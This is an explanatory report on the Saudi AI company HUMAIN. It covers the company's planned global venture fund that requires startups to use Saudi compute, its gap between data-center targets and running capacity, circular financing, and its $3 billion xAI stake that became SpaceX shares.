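# The Saudi AI company HUMAIN's planned global venture fund and the defense of its data centers

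## HUMAIN and what it announced in September 2026

On 3 September 2026 Tareq Amin, chief executive of the Saudi state-controlled AI company HUMAIN, announced that the company would launch a global venture capital fund within the year, possibly larger than the $10 billion first planned. The news site Semafor reported the interview in *Saudi AI firm HUMAIN to launch giant global VC fund this year* (Martin, 2026). Amin said the fund would back only companies willing to run some of their computing in Saudi data centers or bring staff to the kingdom. He also said HUMAIN was "hardening" the data centers it is building, because the US-Iran war had brought attacks on AI infrastructure elsewhere in the Gulf. By his account, demand had not slowed, and customers paid about 30% less for computing than in other countries. Lenders were accepting long-term customer contracts as security, and an agreement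 with Washington gave HUMAIN access to all the chips it needed.

Almost all of this comes from Amin alone, and he was raising money when he said it. Six days later, Hancock (2026) reported in *Saudi’s Humain is planning an IPO and a $2.5 billion fund* that HUMAIN was recruiting staff to prepare a stock market listing and looking for outside investors to pay for data centers. Amin's claims may still be right, but some can be compared with tenders, official statistics and other companies' announcements, which suggest that HUMAIN's operations are smaller than he described in the interview.

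### Origins and ownership

The Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, set up HUMAIN in May 2025. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who chairs both PIF and HUMAIN, announced the company on 12 May, the week of US President Donald Trump's visit to the kingdom. PIF's *HRH Crown Prince launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (2025) describes a single company that would "operate and invest" across the AI industry, so buying stakes in other firms was part of the plan from the start.

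PIF assigned HUMAIN to consolidate data center projects that were already under way. Wamda (2025) reports that an existing business, the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence, was also transferred to HUMAIN in 2025. Amin, a Jordanian-American technology executive, came from the state oil company Aramco, where he had led the technology arm. *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026) reports that Aramco completed the purchase in November 2026, leaving PIF with 51%.

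Both shareholders answer to the Saudi state, and Amin told Martin that he would "absolutely accelerate" construction if "His Royal Highness" asked him to. Dawn's *Saudi Arabia stakes $1tr on AI ambitions* (2025) reported after an investment conference in Riyadh that the country's stated goal is to become the third-largest provider of AI infrastructure, behind the United States and China.

### What HUMAIN sells

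Most of the business involves compute, the processing capacity of AI chips. The usual chip is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which performs many simple calculations at once. A company that needs compute can buy and house GPUs or rent time on someone else's.

AI companies use GPUs for training and inference. In training, the developer builds a model by feeding a very large body of data through the system and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until its output is good. Training a large model takes thousands of closely connected GPUs and lasts weeks or months. Inference is using the finished model to answer a question or do a task. A single request takes little compute, but a popular model receives requests all day, and the operator can divide them among many machines. The difference matters legally for HUMAIN because its understanding with Washington allows Chinese models to run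 on its chips but does not allow Chinese frontier labs to train models there.

HUMAIN divides its work into data centers, cloud platforms, AI models, and applications, according to a release about AMD's joint venture with HUMAIN and the network-equipment maker Cisco (AMD, 2026).

The largest data center project is a 24-square-kilometer campus at Al Sa'ad, in the east of Riyadh. Construction began in March 2026, according to Middle East AI News (2026), a trade outlet. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that HUMAIN and the Saudi developer DataVolt also started building at Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast, in September. Amin described two ways of earning from such sites in a longer interview published on 7 September, *The ‘Switzerland’ of AI* (Martin, 2026). HUMAIN constructs buildings to order for hyperscalers, the handful of very large cloud companies, which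 then buy their own GPUs. It also runs models on its own equipment and charges customers for access.

The clearest example of HUMAIN's cloud business is a service built on Nvidia chips, which the company opened at the start of September 2026. Ismail (2026) writes in *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA-powered AI Cloud in Saudi Arabia* that the Saudi Ministry of Commerce uses the service for regulatory inspections, fraud detection and business registration.

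HUMAIN has its own large language model, ALLaM, designed for Arabic first. Amin told Martin that HUMAIN trained it on about 4,000 GPUs, while OpenAI has hundreds of thousands, and he described the project partly as a way to educate his engineers. He does not think anybody in the Middle East has built a frontier model yet. In the short term, HUMAIN relies on open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run them. Amin wants the company to act as a neutral marketplace for these models.

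The applications are the part an ordinary user would see. HUMAIN released an Arabic chatbot in August 2025 and promoted it as able to understand the language's many dialects and mindful of Islamic values. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) also lists a line of Horizon computers and an enterprise product, Humain One.

### What a gigawatt means

Data center companies measure a site's capacity by the electric power its equipment can draw. One gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW). Under a plan announced in October 2026, HUMAIN would add up to 84 MW of Nvidia systems, which it puts at about 27,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). That is roughly 320 GPUs per megawatt, or 320,000 per gigawatt. The ratio changes with every generation of chips, so it is useful only for rough estimates.

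Amin told Martin that the industry spends $11 million to $12 million per megawatt to build a data center. At that rate, a gigawatt costs $11 billion to $12 billion. This appears to exclude chips, since he said separately that hyperscalers buy their own. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) supports his figure. It estimates that the engineering and construction contract being tendered for a 100 MW facility at Al Sa'ad is worth $1 billion, or $10 million per megawatt.

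### The capacity targets

HUMAIN's published targets for 2030 are inconsistent. For most of the company's life, the usual targets were 1.9 GW by 2030 and somewhat over 6 GW by 2034. Hancock (2026), in *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment*, still gives both figures in September 2026, and IT Business Net's *Gigawatts Are Announced. Megawatts Must Be Energized* (2026) traces the 1.9 GW target to a statement by Amin in November 2025. But on 2 November 2026, PIF and Aramco said in a joint release that HUMAIN would deploy 3 GW by 2030.

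That is over 50% more than the 1.9 GW target for the same year, and the release does not explain the change. Amin had told Martin in September that HUMAIN had "declared" a build towards 3 GW, but he gave no date. In the same round of interviews, he said that he was not raising his construction plans for the moment. It may be that 3 GW was always a stage towards 6 GW and the owners have now set a year for it. HUMAIN may also have begun to count joint ventures that it used to leave out. No document supports either explanation, so the safest course is to quote each target with the date it was stated.

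RCR Wireless' *Humain to launch $10 billion AI fund* gives 6.6 GW by 2030, and Middle East AI News gives 6 GW by 2030. The 2030 date is probably a mistake, since another Middle East AI News article, on the Nvidia cloud, gives 6.6 GW by 2034, in line with nearly every other source.

Martin mentions an even larger figure, the Saudi Ministry of Energy's commitment of 16 GW. That is a promise to supply electricity, so it should not be added to any of the targets. The Saudi government's goal for the entire country is 1.5 GW by 2030, half of what PIF and Aramco now expect from HUMAIN alone.

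### What is running now

The capacity known to be in operation is tiny compared with these gigawatts. Ismail reports that the Nvidia cloud had 1.1 MW working in September 2026. At the ratio above, that is about 350 GPUs. HUMAIN said that customers were using more than 90% of it, which is a good sign for demand but little evidence that the company can fill a site a thousand times larger.

The AMD and Cisco systems are also live, though AMD's release gives no figure in megawatts. A third group of machines runs on Qualcomm chips. HUMAIN was installing the first 1,024 of these in February 2026, with the software company Adobe as the first customer (Ismail, 2026, *HUMAIN begins installing Qualcomm AI racks at data center*). None of these announcements gives a total for HUMAIN.

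| Project | State in autumn 2026 | Planned size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia-based cloud | 1.1 MW running | 35.1 MW by 2027 | Ismail |
| AMD and Cisco systems | Running, no size given | Up to 250 MW in a phase starting in 2027; up to 1 GW by 2030 | AMD |
| Further Nvidia systems | First installations due in the fourth quarter | Up to 84 MW | EconoTimes |
| Al Sa'ad campus, Riyadh | Under construction | 1 GW by 2027 | Middle East AI News |
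| Oxagon campus, Red Sea coast | Construction just begun | 100 MW at first, 1.5 GW in all | MEED |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would mislead. Of the 84 MW of further Nvidia systems, 50 MW is for an unnamed US customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The other 34 MW equals the growth HUMAIN had already announced for its cloud, from 1.1 MW to 35.1 MW, so the two announcements probably describe the same machines.

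All the data centers in Saudi Arabia together had 467 MW of capacity in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 MW in 2021. The communications ministry (MCIT) counts more than 60 of them, built by over 20 companies, in *Saudi Arabia Strengthens Its Global Position in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). HUMAIN had only part of the 467 MW. To reach 3 GW by the end of 2030, it would have to add roughly 750 MW a year from 2027 through 2030, far more than the whole country had at the start of 2026.

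HUMAIN's record is short, but at least one of its early target dates has passed. In August 2025 Amin expected sites in Riyadh and Dammam to open in the second quarter of 2026 with up to 100 MW each, according to Bloomberg Law's *Saudi’s Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025). The announcements of working systems from August and September 2026 include nothing of that size. HUMAIN may have opened the buildings but filled only a small part of them, since "up to 100 MW" is a site's maximum capacity.

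Accounts differ on what will limit how fast HUMAIN can build. Amin told Martin that he is not worried about land or grid capacity. He said he builds only as fast as he can sign customers, because lenders first ask who will buy the output, and that he sells all his capacity before he installs it. A newswire article on IT Business Net identifies the grid connection as the bottleneck. Each new site needs studies, a substation and final approval from the grid operator, and transformers take two to four years to arrive. Both accounts may be true at different times, but signing customers does not shorten the wait for transformers, and that wait matters a good deal when the target is only four years away.

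### Venture funds, and what changes when a state company runs one

A venture capital fund pools money to buy stakes in young private companies. Most of the money comes from outside investors such as pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families, who commit it for around ten years and have no say in individual deals. A management firm chooses the companies. It usually charges a yearly fee of about 2% of the money and keeps about a fifth of any profit.

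The fund earns when another company buys one of its holdings or when the holding lists on a stock exchange. If investors put in $100 million and the fund sells its stakes for $300 million, the managers keep about $40 million of the $200 million profit. Many of the companies will fail, so one or two large successes have to make up for the losses. An independent manager therefore has a fairly simple test for each deal, which is whether the stake could one day be worth many times its price.

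HUMAIN also wants the firms it backs to rent Saudi compute or employ people in the kingdom. "We don't do passive investments", Amin told Martin. Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates described the arrangement to Hancock as "industrial policy in a venture wrapper", meant to pull demand towards Saudi data centers. Under this model, HUMAIN can gain even from a stake that never pays off if the startup rents its machines in the meantime. But the condition excludes promising companies that have no use for Saudi compute and don't want to open an office in Riyadh, even at a good price.

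The two aims fit together well enough for HUMAIN's owners, but less well for outside investors in the fund, who would share the profit on the stakes but not the rent on the data centers. Semafor reported in August 2025 that HUMAIN was considering such investors for the venture arm.

HUMAIN is preparing two other investment vehicles that are easily confused with the global fund. HUMAIN Limitless would invest in and support AI companies inside Saudi Arabia. The $2.5 billion fund that Hancock describes would finance data centers, not buy startups.

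## The proposed fund, from $10 billion in 2025 to a larger one in 2026

The fund that Amin promised in September 2026 is more than a year behind its original date. In May 2025, two weeks after HUMAIN's launch, he told the Financial Times that the company would start a $10 billion fund called HUMAIN Ventures that summer. It would buy stakes in startups across the US, Europe and Asia (Kumar, 2025, *Humain to bankroll AI startups with $10bn fund*). As of 6 December 2026, there was no public sign that HUMAIN had launched the fund.

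### Older Saudi plans for AI money

Saudi Arabia had planned large AI investments before this proposal. In 2024 the New York Times reported that the kingdom had earmarked $40 billion for AI and that PIF was working on a fund with US financiers, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Quartz noted that a fund of that size would be one of the largest ever aimed at AI. Another plan, Project Transcendence, had backing of as much as $100 billion. OODA Loop's *Saudis Plan $100 Billion AI Powerhouse to Rival UAE Tech Hub* describes it as a state-backed entity that would invest in data centers and startups, recruit talent and encourage technology companies to put resources in the kingdom.

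That is very close to what HUMAIN does now. In May 2025 Amin put the cost of HUMAIN's data centers at $77 billion, and the $10 billion fund brought the total to $87 billion. HUMAIN may be Project Transcendence under another name, but this is only a guess based on their similar aims and amounts of money. If so, Amin inherited the idea that companies should bring computing or people to Saudi Arabia.

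### The talks with OpenAI, xAI and Andreessen Horowitz

In the same interview Amin mentioned talks with OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and Andreessen Horowitz. Most accounts connect these talks to other business rather than to investment in the fund. Semafor's *Saudi’s AI company HUMAIN plans $10B venture fund* (2025) describes them as being about joint projects. PYMNTS's *Saudi Arabia Unveils $10 Billion VC Fund* reports them alongside Amin's search for a US company to own part of the data center business, and Arab News' *PIF’s HUMAIN to launch $10bn AI fund in global tech push* (2025) mentions "potential equity partnerships". The uncertainty about the purpose of the talks seems to come from the original article. Its opening, which OODA Loop's *Saudi Arabia seeks to use financial might* reproduces, says only that Amin was discussing HUMAIN's "ambitious plans" with the three firms.

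Middle East AI News' *Saudi HUMAIN to create $10 billion venture fund* treats Andreessen Horowitz's talks with HUMAIN as a continuation of its early 2024 talks with PIF. The PIF talks concerned a fund, so the HUMAIN talks may have too. But no public record shows that Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI or xAI has put money into HUMAIN Ventures.

Middle East AI News also calls the $10 billion "initial funding", which would make a larger fund in 2026 less of a change than it sounds. This is weak evidence, because none of the other accounts uses the word "initial" and the article carries a note that its writer used AI assistance.

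### Fifteen months of investing without the fund

HUMAIN began buying stakes in companies before it had the fund. In November 2025 it led a $900 million financing round in Luma AI, a Californian company that makes video-generation software. Bloomberg's *Saudi’s Humain Backs AI Video Startup Luma at $4 Billion Value* (2025) calls this HUMAIN's first disclosed startup investment. In February 2026 HUMAIN invested $3 billion in xAI. HUMAIN (2026) announced in a press release the same month that it had bought control of ai.io, a sports-technology company in London.

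In August 2026 HUMAIN invested in MOZN, a Saudi company whose software helps banks detect financial crime. Wamda's *Saudi AI firm MOZN secures strategic investment from HUMAIN* (2026) describes the deal as one of the first through HUMAIN Ventures. HUMAIN was therefore using the name a month before Amin said the fund was still to come. The money presumably came from HUMAIN's own capital, so a deal announced under the name "HUMAIN Ventures" is not proof that the $10 billion fund exists.

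The main accounts of Amin's plans include no public explanation from him for the delay. HUMAIN had other things to finance. The deals that Al-Monitor (2025) reported from the Riyadh investment conference in October 2025 were Aramco's planned purchase of a stake in HUMAIN, a $3 billion agreement to build data centers with AirTrunk, which belongs to the investment firm Blackstone, and an agreement with the chipmaker Qualcomm. Robert Mogielnicki of the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington thought that HUMAIN, like other young Saudi technology entities, wanted to convince audiences that the kingdom's ambitions were "very real, feasible, and exciting". Announcing a $10 billion fund early would help with that even if nobody had yet raised the money.

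In an interview published by Miles Kruppa in The Information, Amin said he wanted outside investors to provide "a considerable sum" for the cloud project with AMD and Cisco. That would leave most of HUMAIN's capital for what he called strategic investments, such as acquisitions and AI applications. Under that plan, HUMAIN could supply much of the venture money itself.

Public figures don't show that HUMAIN has $10 billion to spare yet. Abdel Azim reported that Aramco agreed to contribute about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, but that money is for the entire company, including its data centers. Even if all of it went into the fund, it would cover only about a quarter of the original target. PIF could make up the difference, but it wants its companies to ask for less money. Kurt Davis Jr of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that PIF had been "explicit" about this.

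The gap is less serious than it looks, because a venture fund does not need all its money at the start. Investors commit money, and the manager collects it as deals come up, usually over several years. A $10 billion fund that invested evenly over five years would need $2 billion a year. HUMAIN could launch it with commitments from PIF, Aramco and outside investors, so its announced size would be a poor guide to how much cash was available.

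On 12 November 2026 Amin presented HUMAIN's next steps, including a December rollout of its AI stack (its layers of hardware and software) and the launch of HUMAIN+ in 2027, according to Alhamawi (2026) in *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027*. By 6 December HUMAIN was not known to have announced the fund's final size, its manager or any outside investor. It may be raising money privately, and Amin's end-of-year deadline had not yet passed.

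### What the terms are so far

Amin told Martin that the fund would be "really large", because he wanted to invest faster. It would have offices in Saudi Arabia, the US, France and the UK. In the longer interview four days later, Martin describes the foreign offices as part of HUMAIN's own expansion, so the fund may share them. None of the foreign offices is in Asia, one of the target regions in 2025, though HUMAIN may still invest there from elsewhere.

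A startup can meet the fund's main condition by using some computing in Saudi Arabia or by having staff there. A robotics company that spends little on computing could qualify by opening an office in Riyadh, and an AI lab could qualify through its use of Saudi computing without moving any staff.

Amin has not said how large HUMAIN Limitless, the separate vehicle for Saudi AI companies, will be or when it will start. It is also unclear how Limitless and the global fund will divide investments, since HUMAIN invested in MOZN, a Saudi company, under the HUMAIN Ventures name.

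A startup deciding whether to take the money, or an investor deciding whether to contribute to it, would need to know a good deal more:

- who will provide the capital, and how much of it they have committed
- who will choose the investments, and whether that person can refuse a deal that HUMAIN wants for its data centers
- how much computing a company must move, for how long and at what price
- whether any Saudi data center will do, or only HUMAIN's
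- how many employees count as bringing staff
- what happens if a company later breaks its promise
- whether HUMAIN will transfer the stakes it already owns into the fund, and at what valuation

How much the condition matters depends mostly on what share of a company's computing "some" means. At 2%, the condition is close to a formality, but at half, the startup is making a major decision about where its product runs.

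### How a stake becomes data center revenue

If HUMAIN buys new shares in a startup, the startup gets the cash and can spend it on salaries, research or anything else. AI startups usually spend much of their money on compute, and under HUMAIN's condition the startup agrees to buy some of that compute in Saudi Arabia.

If a company the fund has invested in signs a contract to use HUMAIN's data centers, part of the investment comes back to HUMAIN as payment. HUMAIN records these payments as sales and still owns its shares in the company. It can also offer the contract as collateral for a bank loan to build another data center, which will need customers too.

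If the condition is as loose as Amin's wording, the startup could instead rent from another operator in the kingdom. That would bring business to Saudi Arabia but not to HUMAIN.

In this example, all the numbers are invented except the 30% discount, which Amin claims. HUMAIN pays $100 million for a tenth of a startup. The startup spends $50 million a year on compute and agrees to move 40% of it to HUMAIN for five years. The discount cuts the yearly cost of that share from $20 million to $14 million, so HUMAIN collects $70 million over the five years, or 70% of what it paid for the stake.

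The startup saves $6 million a year, $30 million in all. But moving has costs too. Engineers must copy data and adapt software, and the company then has to run its product in two places. Say the move costs $8 million at the start and $2 million a year afterwards, a total of $18 million. The startup still comes out $12 million ahead. With a smaller discount, the result changes quickly:

| Discount on Saudi compute | HUMAIN's sales over five years | Share of the $100 million stake | Startup's gain or loss after moving costs |
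|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $70 million | 70% | $12 million gain |
| 18% | $82 million | 82% | None |
| 10% | $90 million | 90% | $8 million loss |
| 0% | $100 million | 100% | $18 million loss |

With these numbers, the condition costs the startup more than it saves whenever the discount is below 18%. A smaller discount also raises HUMAIN's sales, because a startup with a fixed amount of work pays more when the price is higher. A high ratio of sales to investment can therefore be a sign that the startup got a bad deal.

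HUMAIN would also keep only part of its sales as profit. If the machines, power and staff for this customer cost HUMAIN $10 million a year, it earns $4 million a year at the 30% discount, or $20 million over the contract. If the startup then fails, HUMAIN will have lost $100 million on the shares and made $20 million on the compute, for a net loss of $80 million. An outside investor who had put up half the money for the stake would lose $50 million and receive none of the income from the compute.

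The founders can also ask for a higher share price as compensation. If HUMAIN valued the startup at $1.1 billion instead of $1 billion, its $100 million would buy about 9.1% of the company instead of 10%. The founders and earlier investors would keep roughly $9 million more in shares, enough to cover the loss at a 10% discount. HUMAIN might accept this to win the compute contract, but outside investors in the fund would be overpaying for the shares.

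If HUMAIN sells all its capacity in advance, as Amin says, a startup funded by HUMAIN takes machines that another customer would have rented, so the condition adds no sales. The condition makes more sense for capacity HUMAIN has yet to build, because a portfolio of startups with signed contracts would help persuade lenders.

### Whether Saudi compute is really 30% cheaper

How much a startup gains from the deal depends on the 30% figure, which has little public evidence behind it. Martin reports it without a chip model, contract length or competitor's price. Small customers of large American cloud companies may pay the list price while big ones negotiate discounts, so the same Saudi offer could be cheap for a startup paying list price but ordinary for one that already has a discount.

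Amin's explanation is cheap land and energy, predictable electricity prices, and one of the lowest total costs of ownership anywhere. The claim about cheap energy is plausible, since PYMNTS reports that Saudi Arabia was offering data centers subsidized electricity even though its prices were already among the world's lowest.

But power is only part of the cost of AI computing. By a rough calculation, electricity for one megawatt of computing elsewhere costs about $0.7 million a year, assuming a price of $80 per megawatt-hour. The building adds about $0.8 million a year if it costs $12 million per megawatt and lasts 15 years. The chips add about $2.6 million a year if each megawatt holds 320 GPUs that cost $40,000 apiece and last five years. Electricity is then about 17% of the total, so even free power would not produce a 30% saving.

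If electricity were twice that price, as it might be in an expensive market, the share would rise to about 29%. The claim is therefore more believable when the comparison is with expensive locations than with the cheapest American ones. The calculation leaves out staff, cooling and interest on loans, and interest could matter a lot if Saudi state backing lets HUMAIN borrow cheaply. HUMAIN may also be accepting a lower profit to attract its first customers. The startup saves the same amount whether or not the price is subsidized, but a subsidy can end, so it matters most whether the contract fixes the price.

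The discount could also shrink if prices fall elsewhere. Klawans, in *Saudi Arabia could become an AI focal point*, cites New York Times warnings of a global glut in computing capacity, as governments and companies build data centers faster than they can profit from them. In a glut, a startup with a five-year Saudi contract could pay more than its competitors.

### "Industrial policy in a venture wrapper"

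Mohammed Soliman's description of the fund fits the evidence well. He summarized HUMAIN's offer to Hancock as "take the money, put compute in the kingdom, or bring talent". He thinks HUMAIN would later try to grow companies that use that compute. He also sees the fund as part of a wider trend in which data center operators, AI labs and venture investors are becoming harder to tell apart.

The plans for Project Transcendence support his view, since they already combined investment with recruitment and a push to bring technology companies to the kingdom. The staff option supports it too, because an employee in Riyadh doesn't add to HUMAIN's compute sales, so the option makes sense mainly as national policy. Klawans quotes a description of Saudi Arabia as having a "shallow pool of AI expertise", and foreign companies could bring in engineers who train others or later start their own firms.

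But profit matters too. The ambitions for the fund grew after the xAI investment did well, as an ordinary investor's would. And a government that cared only about filling data centers could offer cheaper compute to everyone, without choosing startups or risking their failure. HUMAIN seems to want both profit and full data centers, and it is unclear from the published terms which comes first when a promising company refuses the condition. Amin's refusal to make passive investments suggests that he would not invest in that company.

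### Whether good startups would accept the condition

A startup that many investors want can take money with no conditions, so HUMAIN's offer appeals most to companies with fewer alternatives. A fund that attracts mainly those companies will probably earn less. Startups also have to consider the war. Hancock writes that securing long-term customers could prove difficult in the current geopolitical environment, and a company that promises its users reliable service may not want to run part of it in the Gulf.

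The best reply is that AI companies are unusual customers. Compute is often their largest expense, so an investor who brings both cash and compute may be more useful to them than one who brings only cash. Luma provides some evidence for this, since it agreed to become the first large customer of a HUMAIN data center. According to Bloomberg, the leading American venture firm Andreessen Horowitz joined the same financing round, so it evidently was not deterred by the arrangement.

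One round proves little, however, and Luma had more to gain than most startups because generating video takes a great deal of computing. A company that sells accounting software with a modest AI feature would save almost nothing by moving, so the condition probably deters good companies of that kind. It is a much smaller obstacle for companies that build or run large models, if the compute is as cheap as Amin claims.

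### Circular financing

Luma's funding is also an example of circular financing, in which a supplier funds a customer that spends some of the money on the supplier's products. HUMAIN led the round, and Luma will rent from HUMAIN. AMD's venture unit also invested in Luma, and AMD provides the chips for its joint venture with HUMAIN, so AMD may have helped finance demand for its own chips. The public announcements do not show which chips Luma will use.

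Such sales can look like independent demand. In the invented example, HUMAIN could accurately report a $70 million contract with a fast-growing AI startup, and a lender might not realize that HUMAIN had invested more than that in the startup. If the startup failed, HUMAIN would lose its investment and its customer at once, and the lender would lose part of its collateral.

Defenders can answer that the startup uses the computing capacity to serve its own customers and would have bought it from someone anyway. Manufacturers have long lent customers money to buy aircraft or telephone equipment, and much of that business was sound. This defense seems right but incomplete. Circular financing is dangerous when the customer could not pay without new money from the supplier, and much less dangerous when the customer's own revenue covers the bill.

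The share of HUMAIN's contracted revenue that comes from companies in which it or its owners hold shares is important, but outsiders cannot work it out. The National mentions an unnamed US customer for 50 MW of planned Nvidia systems. That customer could be a large cloud company with no other connection to HUMAIN, which would be strong evidence of demand, or a company that HUMAIN has financed, which would be rather weak evidence. A stock market listing would bring audited accounts that might show the share, but Amin is aiming to list in 2029.

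### How large $10 billion is

Martin calls the planned fund "giant", and it is compared with most new AI funds. Britain's state-backed fund has £500 million, according to Sovereign AI (2026), the body that runs it, or roughly a fifteenth of HUMAIN's original target. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun's second attempt at a VC fund lands with $100M* that the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Oriol Vinyals joined 224 Ventures, a new private fund that invests $1 million to $5 million at a time. Wamda's *Oman's Phaze Ventures launches two AI funds targeting over $75 million* (2026) describes two Gulf funds backed by Omani state investors.

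| Fund | Main backers | Size in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUMAIN's global fund | HUMAIN; no others known | $10 billion or more, planned | Martin |
| Sovereign AI | UK government | £500 million | Sovereign AI |
| 224 Ventures | Mostly AI insiders | Over $100 million | Stanciuc |
| Phaze Ventures, two funds | Omani state bodies and companies | Over $75 million sought, over $40 million committed | Wamda |

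The other three have secured at least part of their money, but HUMAIN has not shown that it has. They also buy much smaller stakes, so the table overstates how well HUMAIN compares with them. The $10 billion is less remarkable when compared with Saudi state money. OECD's *HumAIn* (2026) reports that PIF has allocated more than $40 billion to AI ventures, including HUMAIN. PIF's total assets are about $900 billion.

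The fund would be far too large for the local market. Hancock reported that startups across the Middle East and North Africa raised $375 million in August 2026, of which six Saudi startups raised $10.25 million. At that pace, $10 billion would cover all the region's startup funding for more than two years. August was a poor month for Saudi Arabia, which had led the region in July, but even a much better month would leave most of the money unspent. To use a fund this large, HUMAIN has to invest abroad, and it then needs some way to bring part of the benefit back to Saudi Arabia.

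A $10 billion fund could make only a few large investments in the major AI companies abroad. HUMAIN's $3 billion purchase of xAI shares, for example, would have used almost a third of it.

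## The $3 billion stake in xAI that became SpaceX shares

HUMAIN's largest known investment began as a data center deal. At the US-Saudi Investment Forum in November 2025, HUMAIN and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to jointly develop more than 500 MW of data centers and computing equipment and to offer xAI's Grok models in Saudi Arabia. Within about three months, HUMAIN had invested $3 billion in xAI, and xAI had been bought by Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. The purchase converted HUMAIN's stake into shares in SpaceX, which listed on Nasdaq in June 2026.

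Amin has called the investment "a home run", and its success is part of the case for a larger venture fund. In mid-November 2026 the shares were worth about $4.0 billion, roughly a third more than HUMAIN paid. That is a good return for less than a year but weak evidence that HUMAIN can pick successful startups.

### How xAI shares turned into SpaceX shares

HUMAIN invested its $3 billion in Series E, xAI's last funding round before the merger. The round raised $20 billion in all, according to Nair (2026), in *SpaceX surge further boosts Saudi billionaire prince’s fortune*, so HUMAIN supplied 15% of it. Investors in each round of a startup's funding usually get their own series of shares at their own price. If xAI had failed, Series E shareholders would have had a claim to their money back before ordinary shareholders received anything.

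SpaceX completed its purchase of xAI on 2 February 2026. HUMAIN announced its investment on 18 February, the same day Argaam published *HUMAIN invests $3B in xAI, converts stake into SpaceX shares* (2026). In its statement, HUMAIN said it had become "a significant minority shareholder" in xAI.

The terms of the conversion are in a draft prospectus, SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A Series E share cost $75.46, and each one became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share. In May SpaceX split every share into five. If HUMAIN paid the standard Series E price, the calculation is:

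- $3 billion at $75.46 a share bought about 39.8 million xAI shares.
- At 0.1433 each, those became about 5.7 million SpaceX shares.
- After the split, HUMAIN had about 28.5 million SpaceX shares, which had cost it about $105.32 each.

The calculation can be checked against Tesla, Musk's car company, which agreed to invest $2 billion on Series E terms and received 18,990,195 SpaceX shares, counted after the split. It gives that number almost to the share. The Saudi investment firm Kingdom Holding, another former xAI shareholder, valued 42.4 million SpaceX shares at $4.47 billion in its books, or about $105 each, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *المملكة القابضة" : قيمة حصتنا في "سبيس إكس" 6.83 مليار دولار* (2026). Kingdom's figure is an estimate of the shares' value before the listing, so it doesn't show what Kingdom paid.

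HUMAIN made no profit on the conversion itself, and all of its gain came afterwards. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Holders Sign Off on 5-for-1 Stock Split Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that the split reduced SpaceX's fair market value from $526.59 a share to about $105.32, the same as HUMAIN's cost per share.

HUMAIN's stake in xAI was small. SpaceX paid for xAI with about 443 million pre-split shares of its own and $2.9 billion in cash. At $526.59 a share, that valued xAI at about $236 billion, so HUMAIN's $3 billion stake was roughly 1.3% of the company. HUMAIN now owns about 0.2% of SpaceX, but it has less than 0.05% of the votes because most of Musk's shares carry ten votes each. As a shareholder, it has almost no power to decide where SpaceX puts its data centers.

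### What the stake has been worth

*Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (SpaceX, 2026) confirmed that SpaceX set the listing price at $135 on 11 June. The shares closed at $160.95 on their first day, rose further for a while, and then fell. The later prices in this table come from *Saudi Arabia’s Wealth Fund Has 80% of Its U.S. Stock Portfolio* (Ehsan, 2026).

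| Date in 2026 | SpaceX share price | Value of HUMAIN's 28.5 million shares | Gain on $3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February, merger | $105.32, adjusted for the split | $3.0 billion | None |
| 11 June, listing price | $135.00 | $3.8 billion | 28% |
| 12 June, first close | $160.95 | $4.6 billion | 53% |
| 30 June | $170.86 | $4.9 billion | 62% |
| 30 September | $150.86 | $4.3 billion | 43% |
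| 17 November | $141.70 | $4.0 billion | 35% |

HUMAIN would break even at a share price of $105.32, about 26% below the November price. SpaceX shares fell 17% between the end of June and mid-November, so a loss is quite possible if HUMAIN keeps its shares. Every $10 change in the share price changes the value of the stake by about $285 million.

### Whether HUMAIN can sell

When a company lists, its existing shareholders normally agree to a lock-up, a promise not to sell for some months, so that they don't flood the market. The draft prospectus set a lock-up of 180 days for most SpaceX shareholders, with shares released in stages. On that timetable, at least 83% of their shares were free to sell by late November, after SpaceX published its third-quarter results. The rest become tradable after the market closes on 8 December, according to *Spacex IPO Lockup Expiration Date* (Carter, 2026).

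If these terms apply to HUMAIN, it could sell about 23.6 million shares by early December and the other 4.8 million or so from 8 December. But some shareholders accepted a longer lock-up. They can't sell their first 20% until SpaceX reports its fourth-quarter results, or the last of their shares until it reports results for the second quarter of 2027.

It is unclear which terms HUMAIN accepted. The shorter lock-up seems more likely, because Kingdom Holding also became a SpaceX shareholder through xAI, owns more shares than HUMAIN, and reported a lock-up of up to 180 days.

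The lock-up also stops shareholders from hedging against a fall in the price or pledging their shares as security for a loan, so HUMAIN could not borrow against locked shares to fund data centers or other investments. Once unlocked, the shares would bring in about $4.0 billion at the November price before tax and fees, well above Aramco's $2.6 billion cash contribution. It is not clear whether HUMAIN has sold any.

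### Where the 500 MW project stands

When HUMAIN announced the investment in February 2026, the Saudi data centers were only a commitment. The company's statement gave no site, opening date or division of costs. It is unclear whether anyone has started building since.

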